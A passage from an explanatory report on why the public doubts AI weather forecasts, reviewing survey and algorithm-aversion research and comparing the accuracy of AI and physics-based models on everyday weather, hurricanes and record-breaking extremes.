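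Pew's medical questions suggest that people can accept AI in a field and still be uneasy about what it produces. In one half of the sample, two-thirds wanted AI to have some role in developing new medicines. Pew asked the other half to imagine getting a promising treatment from a doctor and later finding out that AI had recommended it. 45% said they would feel worse about what the doctor had told them, 13% would feel better, and 41% would not change their view. Inventing a drug and choosing one for a patient are different tasks, so the comparison is loose. But people might likewise approve of weather forecasters using AI and still be uneasy about relying on its forecast to plan a wedding.

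Pew's weather figures date from June 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that general attitudes to AI had barely changed a year later, with 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. Views on AI weather forecasts may still have changed, because the forecasts had been in regular use for longer by then.

### British attitudes to AI in general

It would be helpful to know whether weather ranks as high in the UK, but the most detailed British comparison of AI uses leaves it out. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024, which the institute carried out with the Alan Turing Institute. The respondents came from a panel whose members had been chosen at random, and 62% of those invited took part. They gave their views on eight uses:

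- assessing the risk of cancer from a scan
- facial recognition in policing
- assessing whether someone will repay a loan
- assessing eligibility for welfare benefits
- general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT
- mental health chatbots
- robotic care assistants
- driverless cars

For each use, people rated the benefits and their concerns separately, so the same person could see large benefits and also be very concerned. Benefits outweighed concerns for only the first three. Two years earlier, benefits had outweighed concerns for five of the six uses that appeared in both surveys. Opinion worsened most noticeably on using AI to assess welfare claims, where the share of people concerned rose from 44% to 59%.

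Of the eight, reading a cancer scan is probably the most like forecasting. In both, software looks for patterns in a large amount of data, and a trained person can check the result before anyone acts on it. A weather forecast also makes no decision about an individual, so it can't wrongly accuse someone or refuse them welfare benefits. The British public would therefore probably put weather towards the more acceptable end, as Americans do. This is a guess, though, and facial recognition and loan assessment don't fit the pattern. Both judge individuals, yet people saw more benefit than concern in each.

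Even for cancer scans, 64% of people worried that professionals would rely too much on AI and use their own judgement less. Someone who feels the same about weather might welcome AI as an aid to a meteorologist but still say they lack confidence in an "AI forecast" if they thought the phrase meant no meteorologist was involved.

The survey also suggests that hearing of an AI use does not by itself lead people to accept it. Driverless cars were the best known of the eight uses, at 93%, but the least popular. Publicity about AI forecasts could reduce the number of "don't knows" without making the remaining answers more favourable.

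Actual use of AI is more closely linked to approval. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports a survey of 3,727 UK adults by the polling company Ipsos and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank that wants the UK to adopt AI faster. Of weekly users, 26% saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Regular users were still more positive after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. This doesn't show that using AI makes people trust it, since people who already trust it are more likely to start using it. Gilbert and Zandermann think both happen.

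Their survey is mostly about generative AI. The 38% who named lack of trust as a barrier to using AI were talking about AI content, such as a chatbot's answers. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, so people who have seen this happen have fair reason to be careful with the next answer. Their experience is weak evidence about a model trained on decades of weather maps, but respondents who hear only "AI forecast" may well think of a chatbot.

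## Why might people doubt a forecast they have not used?

The Met Office's accounts of its survey give people's ratings but not their reasons. Respondents may have doubted AI forecasts because they had no experience of them, disliked relying on algorithms, were put off by the word "AI", or wanted a human expert to answer for the forecast. A person could have more than one of these reasons. It matters which reason is most common, because a few years of good forecasts should reassure someone who is merely unfamiliar with AI forecasts but may not satisfy someone who objects to replacing meteorologists.

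### No track record

Edward Pope, who led the survey, says in the Met Office's commentary that without direct evidence "there seems to be a rational scepticism and uncertainty" about what AI forecasts can do. Such scepticism can be reasonable given what a person knows and still be mistaken. Someone who has never compared an AI forecast with the weather that followed has little reason to rate it as highly as the one they check every morning, even if the two are equally good.

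Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues describe a similar account from risk research in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*. It separates confidence, which comes from past performance, from trust, which depends on whether people think they share important values with whoever or whatever they are judging. People who don't know something's record rely on trust. If this is right, the Met Office's respondents could judge physics-based forecasts by their record but had to judge AI forecasts by their impression of AI and the people behind it. However, Bostrom and colleagues note that measures of trust and confidence are so closely related that researchers question whether anyone can separate them, which makes the distinction hard to test.

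If people doubt AI forecasts mainly because they haven't used them, many would probably say they don't know how accurate the forecasts are, as about a fifth of respondents did. They would probably also be wary of any unfamiliar forecasting method, whether or not it uses AI, and people who have examined AI forecasts would probably judge them much as they judge other forecasts.

Some evidence on this last point comes from professionals. *An assessment of how domain experts evaluate Machine Learning in operational meteorology* reports a survey of forecasters and researchers at a 2021 American event that tested experimental storm forecasts. They evaluated machine learning products in much the same way as traditional ones. This agrees with the interviews by Wirz and colleagues, in which none of the twelve forecasters who examined a product before hearing it called AI thought less of it afterwards.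 Both groups were experts who know how to check a forecast, so the public might react differently.

Lack of experience with AI forecasts explains uncertainty about them better than it explains pessimism. A person who knows nothing about AI forecasts could reasonably assume that the Met Office would not issue one that performed badly. Yet even among respondents who gave an opinion, far fewer expected AI forecasts to be accurate than expected the same of physics-based ones. The difference may reflect ordinary caution about replacing something that works, or existing attitudes to algorithms or AI.

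### Losing confidence after seeing errors

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm even when the algorithm performs better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it, with a total of 2,367 participants.

In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read facts about real past students, such as their test scores and work experience, and had to predict how successful each had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups:

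- One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students, followed by the true results.
- Another made its own predictions for 15 students and saw the results.
- Another did both.
- The control group went straight to the next stage.

Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions for ten more students or on their own. Each prediction close enough to the truth earned a dollar.

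People's predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in this task, and 90% to 97% more in a second task, which was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and a person's saw the model do better. They too were generally less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen its results, though in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

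Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in the person competing with it, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares the control group with the groups that saw only the model's results or only the person's.

| Task and competitor | Model, before seeing results | Model, after | Person, before seeing results | Person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, participant's own predictions | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
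| Airline passengers, participant's own predictions | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, another participant's predictions | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The experiment in the last row of the table is the most relevant to weather, because the human forecasts in it were made by somebody else, as they are for the public. Confidence in the person fell by 0.32 points, not much less than the 0.44-point fall for the model. People may be especially forgiving of their own errors.

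Unrealistic expectations probably also played a part. In the larger airline experiment, people in the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had seen its results still expected it to get about 15 right.

These experiments suggest that the public could quickly lose confidence in AI weather forecasts after a few well-publicised failures. They don't explain why the Met Office found that confidence was already low among people who had never knowingly seen one fail. In all four rows, the control group began with more confidence in the model than in the person, so by analogy the public should start out fairly optimistic about AI forecasts.

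### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only the description of where it came from. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. Everyone could then revise their guess. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

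weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and changes to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. Logg and colleagues found similar differences when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one person would find another attractive and good company (0.38 against 0.26). They showed the materials for the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, who on average wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to human advice.

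Logg and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Dietvorst and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. When Logg's team repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's past results, 88% chose the model over another participant and 66% chose it over their own estimate. The team also notes that Dietvorst's participants had preferred the algorithm, or been indifferent, until they saw its errors. The main exception in Logg's experiments was a group of 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source and made less accurate forecasts than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

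This may not apply to weather forecasts, for two reasons. First, the human advice came from other people who had taken part in a study or forecasting competition, not from professional meteorologists. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites earlier studies in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms' forecasts. Second, the journal received Logg's paper in April 2018, years before chatbots made AI a common topic, and the experiments mostly used the word "algorithm".

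Other research doesn't support a general aversion to algorithms either. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, failed to reproduce the finding that people use human advice more than automated advice. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, even though some of the questions were subjective.

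Recent research summaries conclude that people's attitudes to algorithms depend on the situation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that both aversion and appreciation depend on context, with aversion often stronger among experts. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) likewise cites aversion after people see errors, appreciation in other settings, and differences between subjects. According to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), people are more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. All three are short summaries inside papers on other topics, so they show what researchers generally accept but add no new evidence.

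Forecasting the weather is an objective task, so people should accept algorithms for it. Americans' willingness to give AI a role in forecasting suggests that they do. But none of these experiments used weather forecasts. The closest is the Chinese experiment on disaster warnings, which compared an official body with a technology.

*Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025) deals with forecasts in general. It reports that telling people how accurate human and algorithmic forecasts were could remove the effect of feedback on their choices, and that the forecasts' labels also influenced those choices.

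Algorithm aversion does not explain the Met Office's result well, because a physics-based model is an algorithm too, and about 80% of respondents were confident in its forecasts. Logg and colleagues use weather as an example of a subject where people are comfortable with algorithms, since meteorological models have been widely used for decades. An aversion to algorithms in general would lower confidence in both AI and physics-based forecasts, leaving little or no gap between them.

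Aversion to algorithms could still contribute if people didn't realise that physics-based forecasts also come from computer models. Someone might hear "physics-based forecast" and picture a meteorologist studying a chart, then hear "AI forecast" and picture a machine working alone. That person would be comparing an expert with an algorithm. The Met Office's accounts of the survey don't show how many people thought this way.

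### What people hear in "AI"

If the word "AI" causes the doubt, people should rate the same forecast lower when told that AI made it. Higgs (2026) suggests on a University of Reading blog that one reason could be that many people now associate AI with chatbots. Chatbots and AI weather models use many of the same components but do very different jobs.

Because of this association, people who have watched a chatbot make mistakes may have lost confidence in anything called AI, including weather forecasts. The effect Dietvorst and colleagues found in people who saw an algorithm fail could then appear in people who have never seen an AI forecast fail. This is plausible, but Higgs's account of public perception is an informed observation and doesn't include a survey. Some evidence also counts against the idea, since regular users of AI, who have presumably seen the most chatbot errors, are more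 positive about AI than non-users.

Experiments outside weather forecasting show that labels can matter, though not always in the same way. In an experiment reported in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants judged faulty arguments and rated their trust in the commenter. Trust averaged 3.69 when the source was labelled human and 2.93 when it was labelled AI. Two labels that mentioned both averaged 3.39 and 3.06. With no source given, trust averaged 2.83, about the same as for AI given the margins of error. So in this experiment, the "human" label seems to have raised trust, while the "AI" label did not lower it.

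The disclaimer about ChatGPT, by contrast, did make readers rate an article as less accurate. The responses may have differed because people assume a person wrote a news article unless they learn otherwise, but assume less about an anonymous comment. Weather forecasts are probably more like the article. Most people associate them with presenters and meteorologists, so the word "AI" may make them think the experts are no longer involved. The disclaimer also lowered interest in the policy the article described, but didn't change support for it.

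A label can affect behaviour as well as ratings. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites a study in which a chatbot sold as well as professional sales staff, but customers bought less once it disclosed that it was a machine. The chatbot's sales ability hadn't changed, so customers must have bought less because of how they felt about the disclosure. Buying something from a chatbot is very different from acting on a flood warning, where ignoring good advice can be dangerous.

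People respond differently to AI labels. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), one participant reported trusting information less and reading it more critically when it had an AI label. Another said the label made no difference, and some trusted AI more than human professionals. If the same is true of weather forecasts, the 40-point gap could come from a large minority who react strongly against AI, with little change among everyone else.

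"AI" may also suggest a system that nobody understands. Bostrom and colleagues note that users often criticise AI as a "black box" because they can't tell how it reaches its predictions. Scientists have reason for concern because, as Higgs explains, the rules an AI model learns in training may be shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar conditions rather than reflections of how the atmosphere behaves. Researchers can look for shortcuts by changing each input slightly and measuring how much the prediction changes. If a forecast of rain in Leeds depended heavily on the temperature in Brazil a few hours earlier, they would suspect a shortcut.

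This probably matters less to the public. Very few people could explain how a physics-based model works, and Logg and colleagues include weather forecasts among the black boxes people already use in daily life. But people may find it reassuring that somebody understands the forecast, as the name "physics-based" suggests.

### Who answers for the forecast

Some objections to AI have little to do with accuracy. *The AI dilemma* (Met Office, 2026) opens with the organisation's Chief AI Officer recalling that someone had called AI "soul-sucking". A person who feels that way might accept that an AI forecast is accurate and still not want it.

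Participants in the study of health information trusted human professionals more than AI, partly because AI lacked empathy and accountability. Empathy matters less in a weather forecast than in a medical consultation, but accountability matters in both. If the Met Office fails to warn of a dangerous storm, the public can demand an explanation from named people, and ministers can order an inquiry. If an "AI forecast" has no organisation attached, the public has nobody to hold responsible. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that trust in an AI system may depend partly on what people think of its developers, but a respondent who heard only "AI forecast" was not told who the developer was.

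People may also want an expert to make the final judgement. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites studies in which people preferred a human to combine the available information. In Olaiya and colleagues' study of AI-written weather articles, participants had doubts about accuracy, so they recommended human oversight and openness about the use of AI. In BBC News' *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster?*, the Met Office meteorologist Aidan McGivern argues that people want presenters they trust, who can explain the data clearly. McGivern was talking about computer-generated presenters, not AI models, but a survey respondent might easily have had both in mind.

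If this is the cause, confidence should rise when people learn that Met Office meteorologists check an AI forecast and that the Met Office takes responsibility for it. In *Label Over Logic?*, the two labels that mentioned a human alongside AI received higher trust ratings than AI alone, which is consistent with this. But one of them scored only 0.13 points higher, so a brief mention of human involvement may not be enough.

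### What the survey can separate

In the Met Office survey, neither worry about accountability nor fear that AI will miss rare extremes seems to be the main cause of people's doubts. If people were mainly worried about accountability, they should have been more reluctant to use AI forecasts for important decisions than for everyday ones, because it matters more then that someone answers for a mistake. The survey found no such difference. If they shared professional forecasters' fear about extremes, they should have rated AI lower for severe weather than for daily weather, but the two ratings were the same, at least in the rounded figures.

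The gap between physics-based and AI forecasts was about 7 points wider for confidence than for perceived accuracy. If confidence depended only on perceived accuracy, and in the same way for both types of forecast, the two gaps should be about the same size. The extra 7 points may reflect concerns such as accountability, though differences in the wording or answer scales could also explain them. Most of the confidence gap also appears in perceived accuracy. Dislike of AI could still contribute to that part, because people who dislike something may also assume that it works badly.

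The survey can't separate the effect of a lack of experience with AI forecasts from a reaction to the word "AI". It also can't show whether people were thinking of chatbots or imagining a forecast with no meteorologists involved.

A future survey could test these explanations by randomly giving each respondent one of four descriptions of a new forecast:

- a new computer model
- a new AI model
- a new AI model that learns from past weather records and is not a chatbot
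- a new AI model whose forecasts Met Office meteorologists check before issuing them

Comparing the first two descriptions would separate the effect of novelty from that of the word "AI". If either of the longer descriptions restored confidence, the doubt would come from the association with chatbots or the apparent absence of experts. If the researchers sampled at random and split 6,000 respondents into four groups of 1,500, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 3.6 points. That is small enough to detect any effect that accounts for a substantial part of a 40-point gap.

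## Are AI forecasts accurate enough to deserve more confidence?

The best AI forecasts now predict everyday temperatures and hurricane paths more accurately than the best physics-based ones, but their results for strong winds are weaker. Studies published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about record-breaking weather, largely because they scored the forecasts differently.

### How to score a forecast

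If the forecast for Leeds was 14 °C and the thermometer read 12 °C, the error was 2 degrees. To summarise many errors, meteorologists usually square them, average the squares and take the square root, which gives the root mean square error (RMSE). Errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees have a plain average of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.4, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

An average error doesn't show how hard the weather was to predict, so forecasters also measure skill against a baseline. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the formula that the US National Hurricane Center uses:

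skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The Center's baseline for a hurricane's path is a simple statistical model that uses how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving. In 2025 the official two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks had a skill of 72%, so their errors were 28% as large as the baseline's. Researchers comparing two models often use one as the baseline, and skill is then the percentage by which the other reduces the error.

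The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, such as a 60% chance of rain, which a single day can't prove right or wrong. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. If it rains on 60% of such days, a forecaster who says 60% averages 0.24 in the long run, while one who exaggerates to 100% averages 0.40.

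For an ensemble of temperature forecasts, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold. One way to calculate it is:

CRPS = average distance of the runs from the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of runs

Suppose three runs give 28, 30 and 32 °C, and the temperature reaches 31 °C. The runs are on average 1.67 degrees from the outcome and 2.67 degrees from each other. Subtracting half the second figure from the first gives a score of 0.33. Three runs that all gave 30 °C would have the same average but a worse score of 1, because they implied no chance of 31 °C.

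Researchers also have to choose what to check forecasts against. Weather stations measure the weather directly but each covers only one place, while analyses cover the whole planet but can differ from one another for the same day.

### Why training on average error flattens extremes

Suppose a storm will bring a 30 m/s wind to one of two towns, with an equal chance for each, and 10 m/s to the other. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and 20 m/s out in both towns the other half, so its mean squared error is 200. A forecast of 20 m/s for both towns is always 10 m/s out, so its mean squared error is 100. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore tend to predict 20 m/s for both, which is too low for the town that gets the violent wind and too high for the other.

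Over a whole map, this averaging produces the smoothness that Trotta and colleagues noted in AI forecasts. ECMWF trained its single AI forecast, AIFS Single, to minimise mean squared error. A physics-based run calculates one possible outcome rather than an average, so it keeps the 30 m/s wind but may put it over the wrong town.

An AI ensemble can avoid the problem if its developers train it on a probability score. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang and Alexe, 2024) describes a version of ECMWF's model trained on a close variant of one such score, the CRPS. In the two-town example, two runs that forecast 30 and 10 m/s score a perfect 0 for each town, while two that both forecast 20 m/s score 10. Training therefore favours runs that put the storm in different places over runs that blur it.

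### Everyday weather

In 2023, papers on Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast reported that an AI model could match or beat ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on standard tests. Each model produced a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

ECMWF now runs a single AI forecast and an AI ensemble every day alongside its physics-based system. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the single forecast was more accurate than the physics-based one for the vast majority of variables and lead times. ECMWF added the ensemble, which has 51 runs, on 1 July 2025. For forecasts several days ahead, ECMWF says errors are typically 5–15% lower. Rainfall forecasts improved by about 10%, a gain of half a day to a day in lead time, so a four-day AI forecast of rain was about as good as a physics-based forecast for three to three and a half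 days ahead.

The results are more mixed when forecasts are compared with weather station measurements. The AI ensemble was better for temperature at every lead time and for 24-hour rainfall in the first half of the forecast period, but ECMWF found its physics-based ensemble better for wind near the ground.

The physics-based system is also improving. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, upgrades at the end of 2024 brought the largest gain in forecast skill in over a decade. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 and said in its announcement that the new AI model predicted waves and snow cover better than the new physics-based one.

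The AI models start from the physics-based system's analyses, so the upgrade also changed their starting data. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the new AI model scored worse in the Arctic than the old one had before the upgrade. The new model did better than the old one when both started from the new analysis, because its training had included some of the new data. Its ensemble version still generally beat the physics-based system for Arctic temperature when scored against observations.

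The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched three AI-based systems in December 2025. One makes a single forecast, one is an ensemble, and one combines the AI ensemble with NOAA's physics-based ensemble. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) describes the single forecast as comparable to the traditional one. The AI ensemble's forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer. In early tests, the combined ensemble consistently beat both the AI and physics-based ensembles, which agrees with the Australian results on blended forecasts.

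These comparisons mostly use raw model output, while the public sees statistically corrected forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) included a corrected forecast in its test of temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 ensemble had a CRPS, a measure of forecast error, 25% lower than ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble. WeatherGen, the operational form of another Google DeepMind model called GenCast, was 17% lower. But simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's CRPS by 14%. Compared with that corrected forecast, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was about 13% lower and WeatherGen's only 3 or 4% lower. Correction might also improve the AI forecasts, which the test left uncorrected.

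### The path and strength of storms

Hurricanes provide some of the clearest tests because the National Hurricane Center scores every forecast after the season ends. Experienced meteorologists compare many models to make the official forecasts, which in 2025 usually beat all of those models. The exception was Google DeepMind's ensemble, which Cangialosi and colleagues report was slightly more accurate than the official forecast on Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it beat the official forecast from two to five days ahead, in a year when the official forecasts set accuracy records.

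The DeepMind model's lead grew in 2026. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Florida television station Local 10, gives figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September, the model's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones.

AI has a smaller advantage in predicting how strong a hurricane will become. DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official intensity forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, and again across all three basins in 2026. ECMWF's AI model had larger errors than a simple statistical baseline. ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill at predicting intensity in 2025, so the weakness isn't limited to AI. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) explains that global models don't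 capture the fine detail that determines a hurricane's strength. In August 2026, ECMWF added a correction to its single AI forecast that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. It had not yet extended the correction to the AI ensemble, which professional forecasters find more useful.

Steadiness matters as well as accuracy to someone deciding whether to evacuate. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its predictions jumped back and forth from run to run. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that it had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 notes that the Center knowingly gives up a little accuracy for this steadiness.

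In Britain, winter gales matter more than hurricanes. Wessel and colleagues cite case studies in which AI models underestimated the intensity of extreme events, including the peak winds of storms outside the tropics. One of those studies examined Storm Ciarán, which hit the Channel Islands and southern England in November 2023. Given these studies and ECMWF's station results for wind, the case for AI is weaker for wind than for any other variable.

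The blizzard that struck the north-eastern United States on 22 and 23 February 2026 left nearly 20 inches of snow in Central Park, and news reports differed on whether AI or physics-based models had forecast it better. Claims Journal's *AI Got Beat by Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the American physics-based model, the GFS, had consistently predicted a major storm while AI models were less certain. But Sutherland (2026), in *How AI Beat the Old Guard*, points out that on 17 February, five days ahead, ECMWF's AI model showed heavy snow for New York while its physics-based model showed no storm.

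Both accounts are right about the models they describe. The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026) judges that the GFS, a physics-based model, did best, ahead of the AI models. The GFS predicted too much precipitation overall but put the heaviest amounts in roughly the right places. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted far too little, even six hours before the storm. ECMWF's AI model lost track of the storm on the evening of the 17th and didn't fully pick it up again until the Friday, but it still did better than the physics-based one. The GFS also overstated the threat in parts of the Mid-Atlantic, and its history of errors was one reason forecasters had hesitated to believe it.

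### Weather beyond the training data

The professional forecasters whom Wirz and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would fail in conditions absent from its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, the years on which most of the AI models were trained. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for thousands because it covers many cells.

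One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were more accurate than HRES on wind, and all except Pangu-Weather were more accurate on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the previous record, while those of HRES grew much less.

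Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a neural network interpolates between its training examples. It has no examples of how the pattern continues beyond that range, so its predictions stay near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in a physics-based model apply the same way at 41 °C as at 31 °C. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

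Such a ceiling can't be absolute, because the models train on weather from the whole planet, and a temperature that would be a record in Leeds is ordinary in Seville. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar weather had occurred elsewhere.

Scoring forecasts only on the records that happened can also be misleading. In the two-town example, the averaged forecast was 10 m/s too low on every day the first town got 30 m/s, although it was the best single number available beforehand. On those days, a forecast that always put the storm over the first town would look perfect. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, note that even an ideal average forecast can fall further short as researchers select more extreme events,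 so the growing errors don't by themselves prove that a ceiling exists.

Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem and ran other checks. One counted false alarms as well as misses, and another used only cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES did better on both. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the question by scoring HRES and three AI models, including Microsoft's Aurora, against the same analysis for 2022. The table converts the study's rates into numbers for every 1,000 records that occurred, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

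| Model | Heat records predicted | Heat false alarms | Wind records predicted | Wind false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 531 | 990 | 377 | 617 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 298 | 87 | 187 |
| Aurora | 268 | 112 | 98 | 55 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 182 | 42 | 137 |

HRES predicted far more of the records, but about two-thirds of its heat warnings were false. It ranked first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, but at longer lead times it ranked last on a score that typically penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss.

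Whether HRES or Aurora is the better choice depends on how much harm a missed record does compared with a false alarm. HRES predicted 263 more heat records than Aurora but also gave 878 more false alarms. If these warnings were the only information available, HRES would be the better guide for anyone harmed more than about 3.3 times as much by a missed heat record as by a false alarm. This could easily be true of a hospital preparing for dangerous heat. For wind records, the threshold is about 2 times.

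If Aurora's forecasts are usually too mild, though, a forecaster could issue a warning even when it predicts a temperature one degree short of the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea by statistically converting each model's single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including heavy rain. The conversion used the same year's weather as the test, so the result shows how informative the forecasts could be with ideal correction, which a weather service couldn't fully achieve in advance.

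Comparing ensembles is fairer, because both kinds of model then provide a range of outcomes. For heat, AI ensembles have mostly not had the same difficulty with records, though Zhang and colleagues thought they probably would because they learn from the same data. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every run of ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble then predicted nearly 40% too many records. Compared with the raw ensemble's Brier score for records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's was 24% better and the corrected ensemble's was 14% better.

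One example is London on 19 July 2022, when the UK first recorded 40 °C. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every run of the physics-based ensemble predicted a lower temperature than the one that occurred. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen's, gave the actual temperature a substantial chance. For Brussels on the same day, the AI models at first predicted too much heat.

The AI ensembles also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the record temperatures at those stations were hotter than any run of the AI ensembles had predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of those runs may still have correctly predicted that the old record would be broken, but the AI ensembles often underestimated how hot a particular place would get.

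Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, scoring only the part of each forecast that lay beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better than ECMWF's, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

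These gains include improvements from not predicting records that never happen. Such cases accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in two-day heat forecasts. When records did occur, its overall forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Fewer false alarms benefit people who are tired of them, but don't help someone whose main fear is a heatwave that nobody predicted.

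Wessel and colleagues had found that the same model missed fewer records. The difference may arise because the teams checked forecasts against different datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, on which Google DeepMind had refined WeatherNext 2. By Wessel and colleagues' definition, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Because the datasets agree on so few records, small differences between models are weak evidence that one forecasts records better than another.

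### Where public doubt fits the evidence

Respondents to the Met Office survey rated AI forecasts about equally for daily and severe weather, but the forecasts' measured accuracy varies much more from one use to another.

The best AI models predict daily temperature more accurately than physics-based models, whether checked against analyses or weather stations. The evidence therefore doesn't support the belief that AI temperature forecasts are less accurate. But most people would hardly notice the improvement, since cutting a typical error of 1.5 degrees by 13% only brings it down to 1.3 degrees.

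It is reasonable to be uncertain about AI forecasts of local rain. ECMWF's gains are for daily rainfall totals, and Biegert and colleagues tested heavy rain on a grid with points up to about 170 km apart. Neither result shows whether an AI model can predict the hour a shower will reach Leeds. These global AI models also have much coarser grids than the Met Office's UK model.

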